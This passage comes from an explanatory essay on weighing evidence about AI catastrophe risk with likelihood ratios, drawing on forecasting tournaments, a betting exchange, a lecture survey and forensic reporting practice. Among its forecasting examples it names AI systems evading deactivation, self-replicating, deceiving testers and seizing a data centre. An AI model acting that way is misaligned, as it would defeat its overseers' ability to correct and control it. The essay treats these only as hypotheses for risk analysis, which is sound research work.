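Dividing her odds after each answer by her odds now gives the likelihood ratios, which are 1.56 if the crux happens and 0.74 if it doesn't. The same three numbers also determine the two likelihoods, so Alice doesn't have to estimate them directly. Her forecasts imply a 49% chance that such an AI would appear by 2030 if the world is heading for a catastrophe, and a 31.5% chance if it isn't.

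This is easier than judging the two likelihoods directly, but the three answers have to be consistent. If a sceptic has a p(doom) of 0.1%, gives the crux a 10% chance, and would raise their p(doom) to 1.2% if it happened, then their p(doom) without the crux would have to be negative. Sceptics are especially likely to make this mistake, because even a small error in one answer is large compared with 0.1%.

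Conditional forecasting questions can also be ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate p(doom) assuming that the US government passes strict AI laws by 2030. The laws might reduce the risk, but the government may pass them only if AI has already become alarming. To give a likelihood ratio, the forecaster has to consider everything the passage of the laws would reveal, including the reasons for it. A forecaster who says that strict laws would raise their p(doom) may therefore still want the government to pass them.

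### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The most thorough use of this method is the project that produced the 20% and 0.12% estimates in the first section. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and two subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

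The project defined a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each summarised the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

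The concerned group's median p(doom) fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the odds of the two medians fell from 333 to 208, or from 8.4 bits to 7.7. Even this small change overstates the discussion's effect. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and they would presumably have seen that news without the project.

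*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the institute's larger 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion and rewards for sharing good arguments moved neither side much. The 2023 project weakens some readers' suspicion that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk, because each camp could list the other's main arguments in roughly the other's words. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer.

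One sceptic found a mistake in their own estimate by thinking about future updates. They had started at 0.000001% and guessed there was a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low," said the sceptic, who then raised it tenfold.

The size of the gap also depends on what the participants were forecasting:

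| Event | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Gap in odds | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 | 7.7 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 | 5.5 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

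The very bad outcomes in the last two rows include extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill nearly everybody, and how soon. Both camps thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

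### The value of information

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best into questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated the probability that the crux would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

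To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. They use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If $H$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the crux, the value of information is

$$P(C)\, K\big(P(H \mid C),\, P(H)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\, K\big(P(H \mid \text{not } C),\, P(H)\big)$$

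where

$$K(q, p) = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

$K(q, p)$ is the expected improvement in the score from using the new probability $q$ instead of the old probability $p$, if $q$ is right. Alice's question is worth 0.015 bits to her. The best possible question would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which would be worth 0.72 bits, so hers has 2.1% of the maximum value. (These bits measure an expected gain in score, whereas the gaps in the table above are differences in log-odds.)

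The maximum is only 0.011 bits for someone at 0.1%, since that person is already almost sure of the answer. Percentages of the maximum are therefore better than raw values for comparing the camps. Each participant had a personal best question, and its value had a median of 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. To show what these percentages mean, Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters, each of whom has a crux with a 20% chance of happening:

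| | p(doom) | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood if catastrophe | Likelihood if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster, now | 25% | | | |
| The crux happens | 6.2% | 0.20 | 5% | 25% |
| The crux doesn't happen | 29.7% | 1.27 | 95% | 75% |
| Sceptic, now | 1% | | | |
| The crux happens | 3.37% | 3.45 | 67% | 20% |
| The crux doesn't happen | 0.41% | 0.41 | 33% | 80% |

By these ratios, either crux would be strong evidence compared with ordinary news. If the sceptic's crux happened, it would provide 1.8 bits of evidence for higher risk, and the concerned forecaster's would provide 2.3 bits for lower risk. Since the cruxes point in opposite directions, they must be different questions. Neither forecaster expects to learn much, because each thinks their own crux probably won't happen.

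The real participants followed this pattern. Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment, such as whether researchers would find a solution that should work in theory. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2% if this happened, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in AI systems that had caused harm by seeking power. They tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and want a demonstration.

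Each camp's most valuable question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and for the sceptics, whether the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament would raise their median estimate of the probability of extinction to 5% or more. This may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has turned up. But outsiders can't tell from these questions what that evidence might be.

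Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median participant in each camp would not update at all on whether the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether the government required companies to test AI models before release, or whether AI became a partisan issue.

The group medians can't be converted into likelihood ratios. For one question about dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median p(doom) was 20% if the answer was yes and 12% if it was no. Compared with the group's starting median of 25%, these give ratios of 0.75 and 0.41, as if both answers were reassuring. No consistent person could believe this, and the pattern arose only because the medians came from different people. Comparing ratios therefore requires the individual forecasts. The rankings are also uncertain because the camps were so small. When the researchers redrew their samples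 at random, most of the ranking of the sceptics' questions turned out to be noise.

### Would the answer close the gap?

A question can teach two people a lot without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. They measure the disagreement between people with probabilities $a$ and $b$ by asking what each would gain in score by adopting the other's view if the other was right, and adding the two gains. The sum simplifies to

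$$(a - b)\left(\log \frac{a}{1-a} - \log \frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

Disagreement between two people is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. The value of discrimination is their disagreement today minus their average disagreement after they learn the answer to the question. They may disagree about how probable each answer is, so the average weights each answer by a compromise between their probabilities (the geometric mean of their odds). A positive value means that they should expect to converge, and a negative value that they should expect to move further apart.

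The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A typical pair for this question was a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap in bits |
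|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 7.2 |
| p(doom) if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 7.6 |
| p(doom) if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 6.9 |

The compromise probability of the crux is 22%. On average, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as 1.2 percentage points of the gap. But the two possible gaps after the answer average 21.7 points, so the gap would shrink by only about 1.0 point. Measured in bits, it would shrink by 0.12, or less than 2%.

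Yael's likelihood ratios are 1.48 if METR finds the abilities and 0.81 if it doesn't, and Blake's are 1.10 and 0.98. Yael and Blake agree on the direction, but Yael would update more on either result. If METR finds the abilities, the two will move further apart. The convergence comes from the case where METR doesn't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried.

Yael doesn't expect to converge with Blake. At Yael's 31.5% probability for the crux, the average future gap is still 22.7 points. At Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points, so the expected convergence comes entirely from Blake's belief that Yael is overestimating the chance of bad news. In general, a crux can be expected to bring two people closer only if they give it different probabilities. If they give it the same probability, each expects their own p(doom) to stay the same on average, so the gap between them can't be expected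 to shrink and the value of discrimination is never above zero.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an almost perfect crux. One person has a p(doom) of 1% and another 40%, and they disagree only about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. The first gives this a 1% chance and the second 44%. Both would go to 90% if it happened and below 1% if it didn't. Although they agree about what the growth would mean, it would have a likelihood ratio of 891 for the first person and 13.5 for the second, because the second person's p(doom) already includes a high chance of it. If they compared only ratios, they would conclude that they disagreed greatly about the evidence, so it's better to publish the conditional probabilities as well.

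Some questions would widen the disagreement between the camps. The worst was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. One concerned participant, Riley, would lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic, Claire, put the probability at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the question would probably widen the gap by making Riley more worried.

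Members of the same camp also disagreed about what explosive growth would mean for risk. Of the 22 participants, ten thought a year of more than 15% global growth by 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that only a controllable AI could produce such growth, and others that an AI this powerful would be dangerous. The concerned camp split six to five, so two people with almost the same p(doom) could have reported ratios on opposite sides of 1.

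Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of information, keeping the sceptics' updates but using the concerned camp's probabilities for the cruxes. For the METR question, the value rose about 120-fold. The sceptics had expected to learn little mainly because they thought METR was unlikely to find the abilities, not because they would have dismissed such a finding. If METR did find them, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10.

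### Several questions at once

Even if a single crux closes only 5% of the gap, many questions will have been answered by 2030, and together they could close more. The project didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes happened together. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the cruxes are probably related, since a world where models seek power is more likely to be one where they can also write and deploy other AI systems. Multiplying their ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

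The institute's conditional trees project uses forecasts from AI experts to arrange questions in a tree, in which each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. To see how a tree handles the overlap, suppose someone's p(doom) is 10%, and the first question is whether an evaluator finds that a model can replicate itself and evade shutdown.

| First answer | Next question | Answer | Chance of this path | p(doom) | Ratios along the path |
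|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (20%) | Do governments pause AI development? | Yes | 8% | 10% | 3.0 × 0.33 |
| Yes (20%) | Do governments pause AI development? | No | 12% | 35% | 3.0 × 1.6 |
| No (80%) | Does AI automate most AI research? | Yes | 24% | 15% | 0.6 × 2.6 |
| No (80%) | Does AI automate most AI research? | No | 56% | 2.5% | 0.6 × 0.38 |

The ratios in each row can be multiplied because the later one already takes the earlier answer into account, as the chain rule requires. A pause after the alarming discovery returns the person's probability to 10%. The first question alone provides 8% of the maximum value of information, and the whole tree provides 17%. But trees grow quickly. With ten questions on every path, a forecaster would face 1,023 questions, most of which assume a long series of events that will never happen.

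### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has long argued with Yudkowsky about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI will be. In early 2022, he tried to turn part of that disagreement into a test, with the terms set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Each gave a probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%.

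A gold medal was therefore twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. Christiano wrote that if it happened, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky should name a higher probability in advance if he wanted more credit for being right. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold medal but lost 0.44 bits without one.

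Christiano also announced how a gold medal would change his other beliefs:

| Christiano's belief | Before | If an AI wins gold | Ratio | Implied belief if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that reshapes the whole economy) | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 23.7% |
| A hard takeoff (a sudden leap to very powerful AI) | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

He offered these as rough figures. The last column follows from his 8% forecast and shows that he expected to learn very little if nothing happened. He also said that a silver or bronze medal would not lead to any of these updates, since he thought those much more likely. So when an AI system reached the silver standard in July 2024, he had already ruled out treating it as a partial win for Yudkowsky.

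Yudkowsky won the bit in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard. Readers at first disagreed about whether OpenAI's announcement met the terms, but a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and one commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

It's less clear what else the bet showed. One observer remarked that by the time it was settled, they could no longer remember which views had led the two men to disagree. Christiano had warned from the beginning that the bet would show little. He was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and because few people had invested in theorem proving, the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is gradual in areas with heavy investment. The two men had looked for questions closer to their real disagreement but found none that both thought would be settled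 in time. For example, Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view, more than his own, made it likely that the world economy would double within four years before the end of the world.

Christiano had at first written that anyone who trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, and Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that people might reasonably not update much. He said he didn't think he or Yudkowsky had particularly careful views. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared two people's guesses after a few hours' thought, not their deeper models of AI. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the 8% and 16% forecasts reflected those models, and that otherwise both models would have implied 12%. The likelihood ratio is then 2 between the forecasts, but only 12.4% to 11.6%, or 1.07,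 between the models.

Christiano's announced updates were also about when and how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Using them to update a p(doom) would require another conditional forecast, the probability of catastrophe given a hard takeoff.

### Do better forecasters worry more or less?

Bits from one bet are few, but the 2022 tournament asked 169 people 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares what superforecasters and subject experts had predicted. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

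| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

It would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios to get 65 to 1 for the experts, or six bits. Anyone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done better on all four questions, so they amount to little more than one surprise counted four times. The four are also a selection from the 38 questions. On two climate questions, the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential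 Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well over all the settled questions.

The institute hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. But the correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates was close to zero for every long-run risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would therefore hardly change the group's p(doom). This doesn't show that worried and sceptical forecasters are equally likely to be right. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur, and simple rules such as "nothing will change" beat the individual forecasters. Someone who is good at predicting these may not be good at judging whether AI will cause an abrupt change.

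The next set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The sceptics can therefore be right on many such questions and gain little each time, but lose a lot on a single surprise. Adding up the bits would account for this, unlike counting how often each side was right. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a camp that was right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

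### Before and after a lecture

Conditional forecasts record the updates people expect to make, and surveys can record their actual updates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

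About 180 people came, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine respondents moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

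Kestin and Soares print likelihood ratios next to their p-values, in line with Soares's earlier proposal for scientific journals. The largest is 3,734 to 1, which a hurried reader could take for evidence that AI is dangerous. The two hypotheses it compares are about the audience. One is that people who changed their answer were equally likely to move up or down, and the other is that 29 out of 35 of them would move up, which is exactly what happened:

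$$\frac{(29/35)^{29}\,(6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}} \approx 3{,}734$$

The ratio is also the largest possible, because Kestin and Soares chose the second hypothesis to fit the data. Giving equal weight to every possible share of upward moves reduces it to about 590. That is still strong evidence that the audience's answers shifted upwards, but it isn't evidence about whether the audience was right to shift.

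The audience gave the arguments a much smaller ratio. Someone who moves from 50% to 70% multiplies their odds by 2.3, while the change in the mean corresponds to a factor of 1.3. The ranges also hide some updates, since a person who went from 21% to 39% would have multiplied their odds by 2.4 and still counted as unchanged.

People who knew least about the subject moved most. Nine of the 15 who had heard a little about it moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. This is roughly what we would expect if the experts had already counted the arguments in their priors. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have gained more from the counterarguments, though they warn that two people are too few to show a trend.

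The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. They could also guess that he would argue that AI is dangerous. If they had allowed for that, they should have expected the talk to leave their p(doom) unchanged on average. The 6-point rise may mean that the arguments were better than they expected, or that they didn't discount a one-sided talk enough. A future survey could help separate these explanations by asking people before the talk how much they expect it to change their minds.

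## Reporting to readers who start from different priors

People who read a published likelihood ratio will have many different priors, and each of them needs a different posterior. For a reader with prior $p$, evidence with a likelihood ratio of $L$ leads to a posterior of

$$\frac{Lp}{1 - p + Lp}$$

An author can do this arithmetic for several kinds of reader and print the results. With a ratio of 10, they are:

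| Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |

An author who started at 10% and published only the 53% would have helped the third reader and told the others very little.

### Showing a range of priors

Statisticians call this approach robust Bayesian analysis. James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. An author using it picks a class of priors instead of a single one, and reports the lowest and highest posteriors the class allows. This is easy for a yes-or-no hypothesis with a fixed likelihood ratio, because a higher prior always gives a higher posterior. With a ratio of 10, everyone who starts between 1% and 10% ends between 9% and 53%.

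Choosing the class of priors is harder. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists Berger's criteria, which include that a class should be easy to interpret and big enough to reflect people's uncertainty about the prior. But if an author allows every possible prior, the posterior can usually be anything from 0 to 1, and the reader learns nothing. A p(doom) report therefore has to exclude some people's priors. A class from 0.12% to 20% covers the medians of the sceptical and worried camps, but not the sceptic in the same project who put the risk at one in a billion.

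One common compromise is to start from a base prior and allow for some error in it. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the range of posteriors that results. If $\pi_0$ is the base prior and $\varepsilon$ is the share of it that might be wrong, the class contains every prior of the form

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\,\varphi$$

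where $\varphi$ can be any distribution the author is willing to consider. Reader X from the section on defining hypotheses, for example, started with a p(doom) of 20% spread over six scenarios, and moved to 34% after a report that a model had deceived its testers. Suppose X keeps 90% of that prior and lets the other 10% fall on any of the six scenarios. X's posterior could then be anywhere from 28% to 46%. The top of the range comes from putting the loose 10% on a takeover by misaligned AI, and the bottom from putting it on "alignment is hard but solved". These are the two scenarios that make the report most probable, so they are where a mistake in the prior does most damage.

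Surprising evidence can also widen a disagreement that looked negligible. Two sceptics at 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, they are at 9% and 17%, eight points apart. Their log-odds differ by about 1.0 bit both before and after, so the evidence has made their existing disagreement matter.

### Working backwards from a decision

An author can also start with the posterior and work out which prior a reader would need to reach it. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this idea to a 1950 book by I. J. Good, who pointed out that Bayes' theorem works in either direction:

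$$\text{prior odds needed} = \frac{\text{posterior odds}}{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Suppose a government would act on AI risk if the probability of a catastrophe were above 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, everyone whose prior was above about 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 990, should now act. Those whose priors were above 1% should have acted already, so the evidence changes the decision only for people between 0.1% and 1%. An official who can't choose between a prior of 2% and one of 20% doesn't need to, because the decision is the same.

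Good applied the method to extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior. If someone guesses a series of random digits correctly, each digit gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of perfect extrasensory perception. Good imagined the results of such an experiment and asked what people would conclude. Anyone who would believe in it after 20 correct guesses in a row must have prior odds of more than 1 in $10^{20}$, and anyone who would still disbelieve after three must have prior odds of less than 1 in 1,000. He called this the Device of Imaginary Results.

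The device is a good test of very low p(doom)s. Suppose a sceptic puts p(doom) at one in a billion, but agrees that catastrophe would be at least 1% likely if an AI system seized a data centre and held it for a week. Suppose they also think such a seizure is at most 1,000 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their prior must then be at least 0.001%, which is 10,000 times their stated figure. To keep the stated figure, they would have to think catastrophe much less than 1% likely even after the seizure.

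Held and colleagues acknowledge that some statisticians regard the method as cheating, since it lets people pick whatever prior produces the conclusion they want. An author can avoid this by publishing the prior needed for the conclusion and leaving readers to judge whether it is reasonable. But a campaigner could still say "you only have to believe 0.1%" and rely on 0.1% sounding small.

Readers need something to compare the required prior with, and in medicine they often have it. The RECOVERY trial found that corticosteroids reduced the odds of death for hospital patients with COVID-19 by about 41%. Under Robert Matthews's version of reverse-Bayes analysis, a person who remained unconvinced would need good reason to think that steroids could hardly reduce the odds by more than 16%. Held and colleagues also express this scepticism as an imaginary earlier trial that found no benefit, with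 389 deaths among 1,038 patients in each group. A doctor can ask whether anything like that much contrary evidence exists. Nobody can describe a prior of 0.1% for AI catastrophe in this way, so reverse-Bayes analysis shows people which prior to argue about but gives them little to settle the argument.

### How forensic scientists divide the work

Forensic scientists regularly report to people whose priors they don't know. An examiner who finds glass on a suspect's coat can estimate how probable that is if the suspect broke the window and if they didn't, but may know nothing about the suspect's alibi. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), in its *Guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), tells examiners to report how probable the findings are under each side's account of events, not how probable either account is. The court then combines the ratio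 of these two probabilities with the other evidence. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had worked this way since 2010. ISO's international standard on interpreting forensic evidence, *Forensic sciences* (2025), applies to all forensic disciplines, whether the opinion comes from a statistical model or directly from human judgement.

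Several of ENFSI's rules would suit AI risk debates. Examiners should estimate the probabilities of the possible findings before they look at the evidence, at least to within a factor of ten. They should give numbers instead of words such as "rare", and may rely on their own experience if they can document it. They can't evaluate a finding without an alternative hypothesis, and they mustn't choose one to maximize the likelihood ratio.

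ENFSI also warns against answering an easier question than the one in dispute. In one of its examples, a suspect accused of a sexual assault has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. The examiner could report an enormous likelihood ratio favoring the victim over a stranger as the source of the DNA. But nobody disputes whose DNA it is, and a court might mistake that ratio for evidence of the assault.

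The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a test result is 50 times as probable if a model is deceptive as if it is honest. Suppose also that such a model would be deceptive 60% of the time in a world heading for catastrophe and 40% of the time in a world that isn't. The result's ratio for catastrophe is then only about 1.5:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.02}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.02} \approx 1.5$$

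If deceptive models are 1.5 times as common in worlds where AI causes doom as in worlds where it doesn't, even a perfect test for deception can't give a likelihood ratio above 1.5 for doom. An engineer who reports "50 to 1" without saying that the ratio is for deception may lead readers to multiply their odds of doom by 50.

### The shoe print case

English judges have been less enthusiastic about likelihood ratios. The best-known case is *R v T*, a 2010 murder appeal about shoe prints. *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012) describes how an expert compared the marks at the scene with a pair of Nike trainers from the defendant's house. He compared the pattern and three other features, using a database of shoes his laboratory had inspected, and testified that there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks.

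The Court of Appeal held that footwear statistics were too unreliable for an expert to base an opinion on mathematical formulae, according to LCCSA's *R v T (2010)* (2010). The case summary *T, Regina v* adds that an examiner who goes beyond saying whether a shoe could have made a mark should call the opinion subjective and explain the factors behind it. Examiners should also avoid the word "scientific", which might make a jury think the opinion is more precise than it is.

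Forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a statement in response. *Evidence evaluation* (2011) expanded on the statement and warned that parts of the judgment could harm forensic science. The Open University calls the case a judicial blunder. It points out that people could find a mistake in the expert's reasoning only because he had set out the calculation, and might have missed it if he had just said "moderate support".

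The resulting rules are odd, as a later appeal, *R v South* (2011), shows. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) concludes from the case that an expert may still give the verbal equivalent of a likelihood ratio, provided they don't call it scientific. The expert may even say how probable it is that a particular shoe made the mark, if this is a personal judgement based on experience rather than systematic data. That probability is a posterior, which ENFSI tells experts to leave to the court.

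The court was right that juries should know when a number is subjective, and readers should likewise know that every likelihood ratio for AI catastrophe is subjective. But removing the number makes the opinion harder to check without making it less subjective.

### Can an expert hand over a ratio?

Steve Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raise a more basic objection. Bayes' rule tells one person how to update, so jurors should multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. If they use the expert's ratio, they mix two people's judgements, which the rule doesn't justify. In Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*, Lund says that two people can reason correctly and still reach very different ratios, and asks which one a juror should believe.

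Readers X and Y have this problem because they agree on every likelihood and still get factors of 2.1 and 0.73. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) defended forensic practice in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, their reply to Lund and Iyer. Defenders of that practice say that experts who report a ratio also explain to the jury which hypotheses they compared, how they chose each probability and how well they have tested their methods, so that jurors can decide how far to trust the ratio.

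Jurors can make that decision using Bayes' rule, by treating the expert's statement as a piece of evidence. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of 10. A reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the expert's judgement is sound, and that a sound expert would report this 50% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false. An unsound expert would report it 20% of the time either way. The reader's own ratio is then

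$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.41}{0.095} \approx 4.3$$

This answers Lund and Iyer in principle, since the 4.3 is the reader's own, but in practice the reader needs to know how reliable the expert is. In one study, handwriting examiners who estimated how common various features of handwriting are were wrong by an average of 20 percentage points. An error of that size could turn a likelihood of 10% into 30%, and a ratio of 9 into 3. The handwriting researchers could count the features in a sample, but nobody can count how often labs shelve models in worlds that end in catastrophe.

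### What lay readers do with a ratio

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers in which researchers presented numerical ratios to people such as students and potential jurors. Many of the studies asked people for their odds before and after the evidence. Dividing the second by the first gives the effective ratio, which measures how far the evidence moved people. With one possible exception, the effective ratio was closer to 1 than the ratio people had been given, and usually much closer. Groups told that evidence was a million times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other often had a median effective ratio below 10.

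Part of that shortfall comes from how the researchers asked the question. Someone who can answer only in whole percentages from 1 to 99 can't have an effective ratio above 9,801. Distrust explains some of it too. People gave the same ratio more weight for DNA than for shoe prints, which is reasonable if they think shoe print experts make more mistakes. But neither explanation seems to be enough. When one experiment presented a ratio of 100 in three ways, the median effective ratio was below 10 each time.

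People usually gave more weight to larger ratios, but most studies compared only two values, one small and one huge. The few that tested more values suggest that people may sort ratios into two groups, with a boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. For example, participants in one experiment ended with about the same probabilities after a ratio of 5 as after 55, and about the same after 550 as after 550,000. Morrison and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. It would be a problem for AI risk, where nearly all honestly estimated ratios fall in the lower group and readers may not distinguish a 2 from a 40.

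Explaining ratios doesn't help much either. In a 2025 study, participants watched videos of an expert's testimony, and some also received an explanation of likelihood ratios. Among those who received it, 7 of 232 updated by the correct amount, compared with 2 of 272 of the others. These figures leave out people who started at even odds and gave the ratio as their posterior odds, because that answer is correct but could also come from the prosecutor's fallacy. The fallacy is to mistake the ratio for the odds of the hypothesis. A reader who made this mistake with a ratio of 10 for AI catastrophe would put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, whatever their prior.

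A table of priors and posteriors, like the one above for a ratio of 10, may not be enough to prevent this. When Nance and Morris gave mock jurors a similar chart in experiments in 2002 and 2005, the average answers still fell short. Morrison and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows the best way to present a ratio. People who read about AI risk and can type their own prior into a calculator might do better than jurors, but this is a guess.

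### Words instead of numbers

Many forensic laboratories translate likelihood ratios into words. On ENFSI's scale, a ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak support", 10 to 100 is "moderate", 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong" and 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong". The examiner must choose the number before the words, and the report should show the ratio's order of magnitude.

The low end of the scale causes the most misunderstanding. When researchers told people that evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a hypothesis, with an intended ratio of about 5, some took it as evidence against the hypothesis. Morrison and colleagues call this the weak-evidence effect. They also found it when the ratio was shown as a mark just to the right of centre on a line, but not when it was given as the number 4.5 or 5.5. ENFSI tells examiners to add an explanation if "weak support" could mislead a reader. Most news about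 AI has a ratio below 10, so an author who writes that a piece of news "weakly supports" the case for catastrophe may lower some readers' p(doom).

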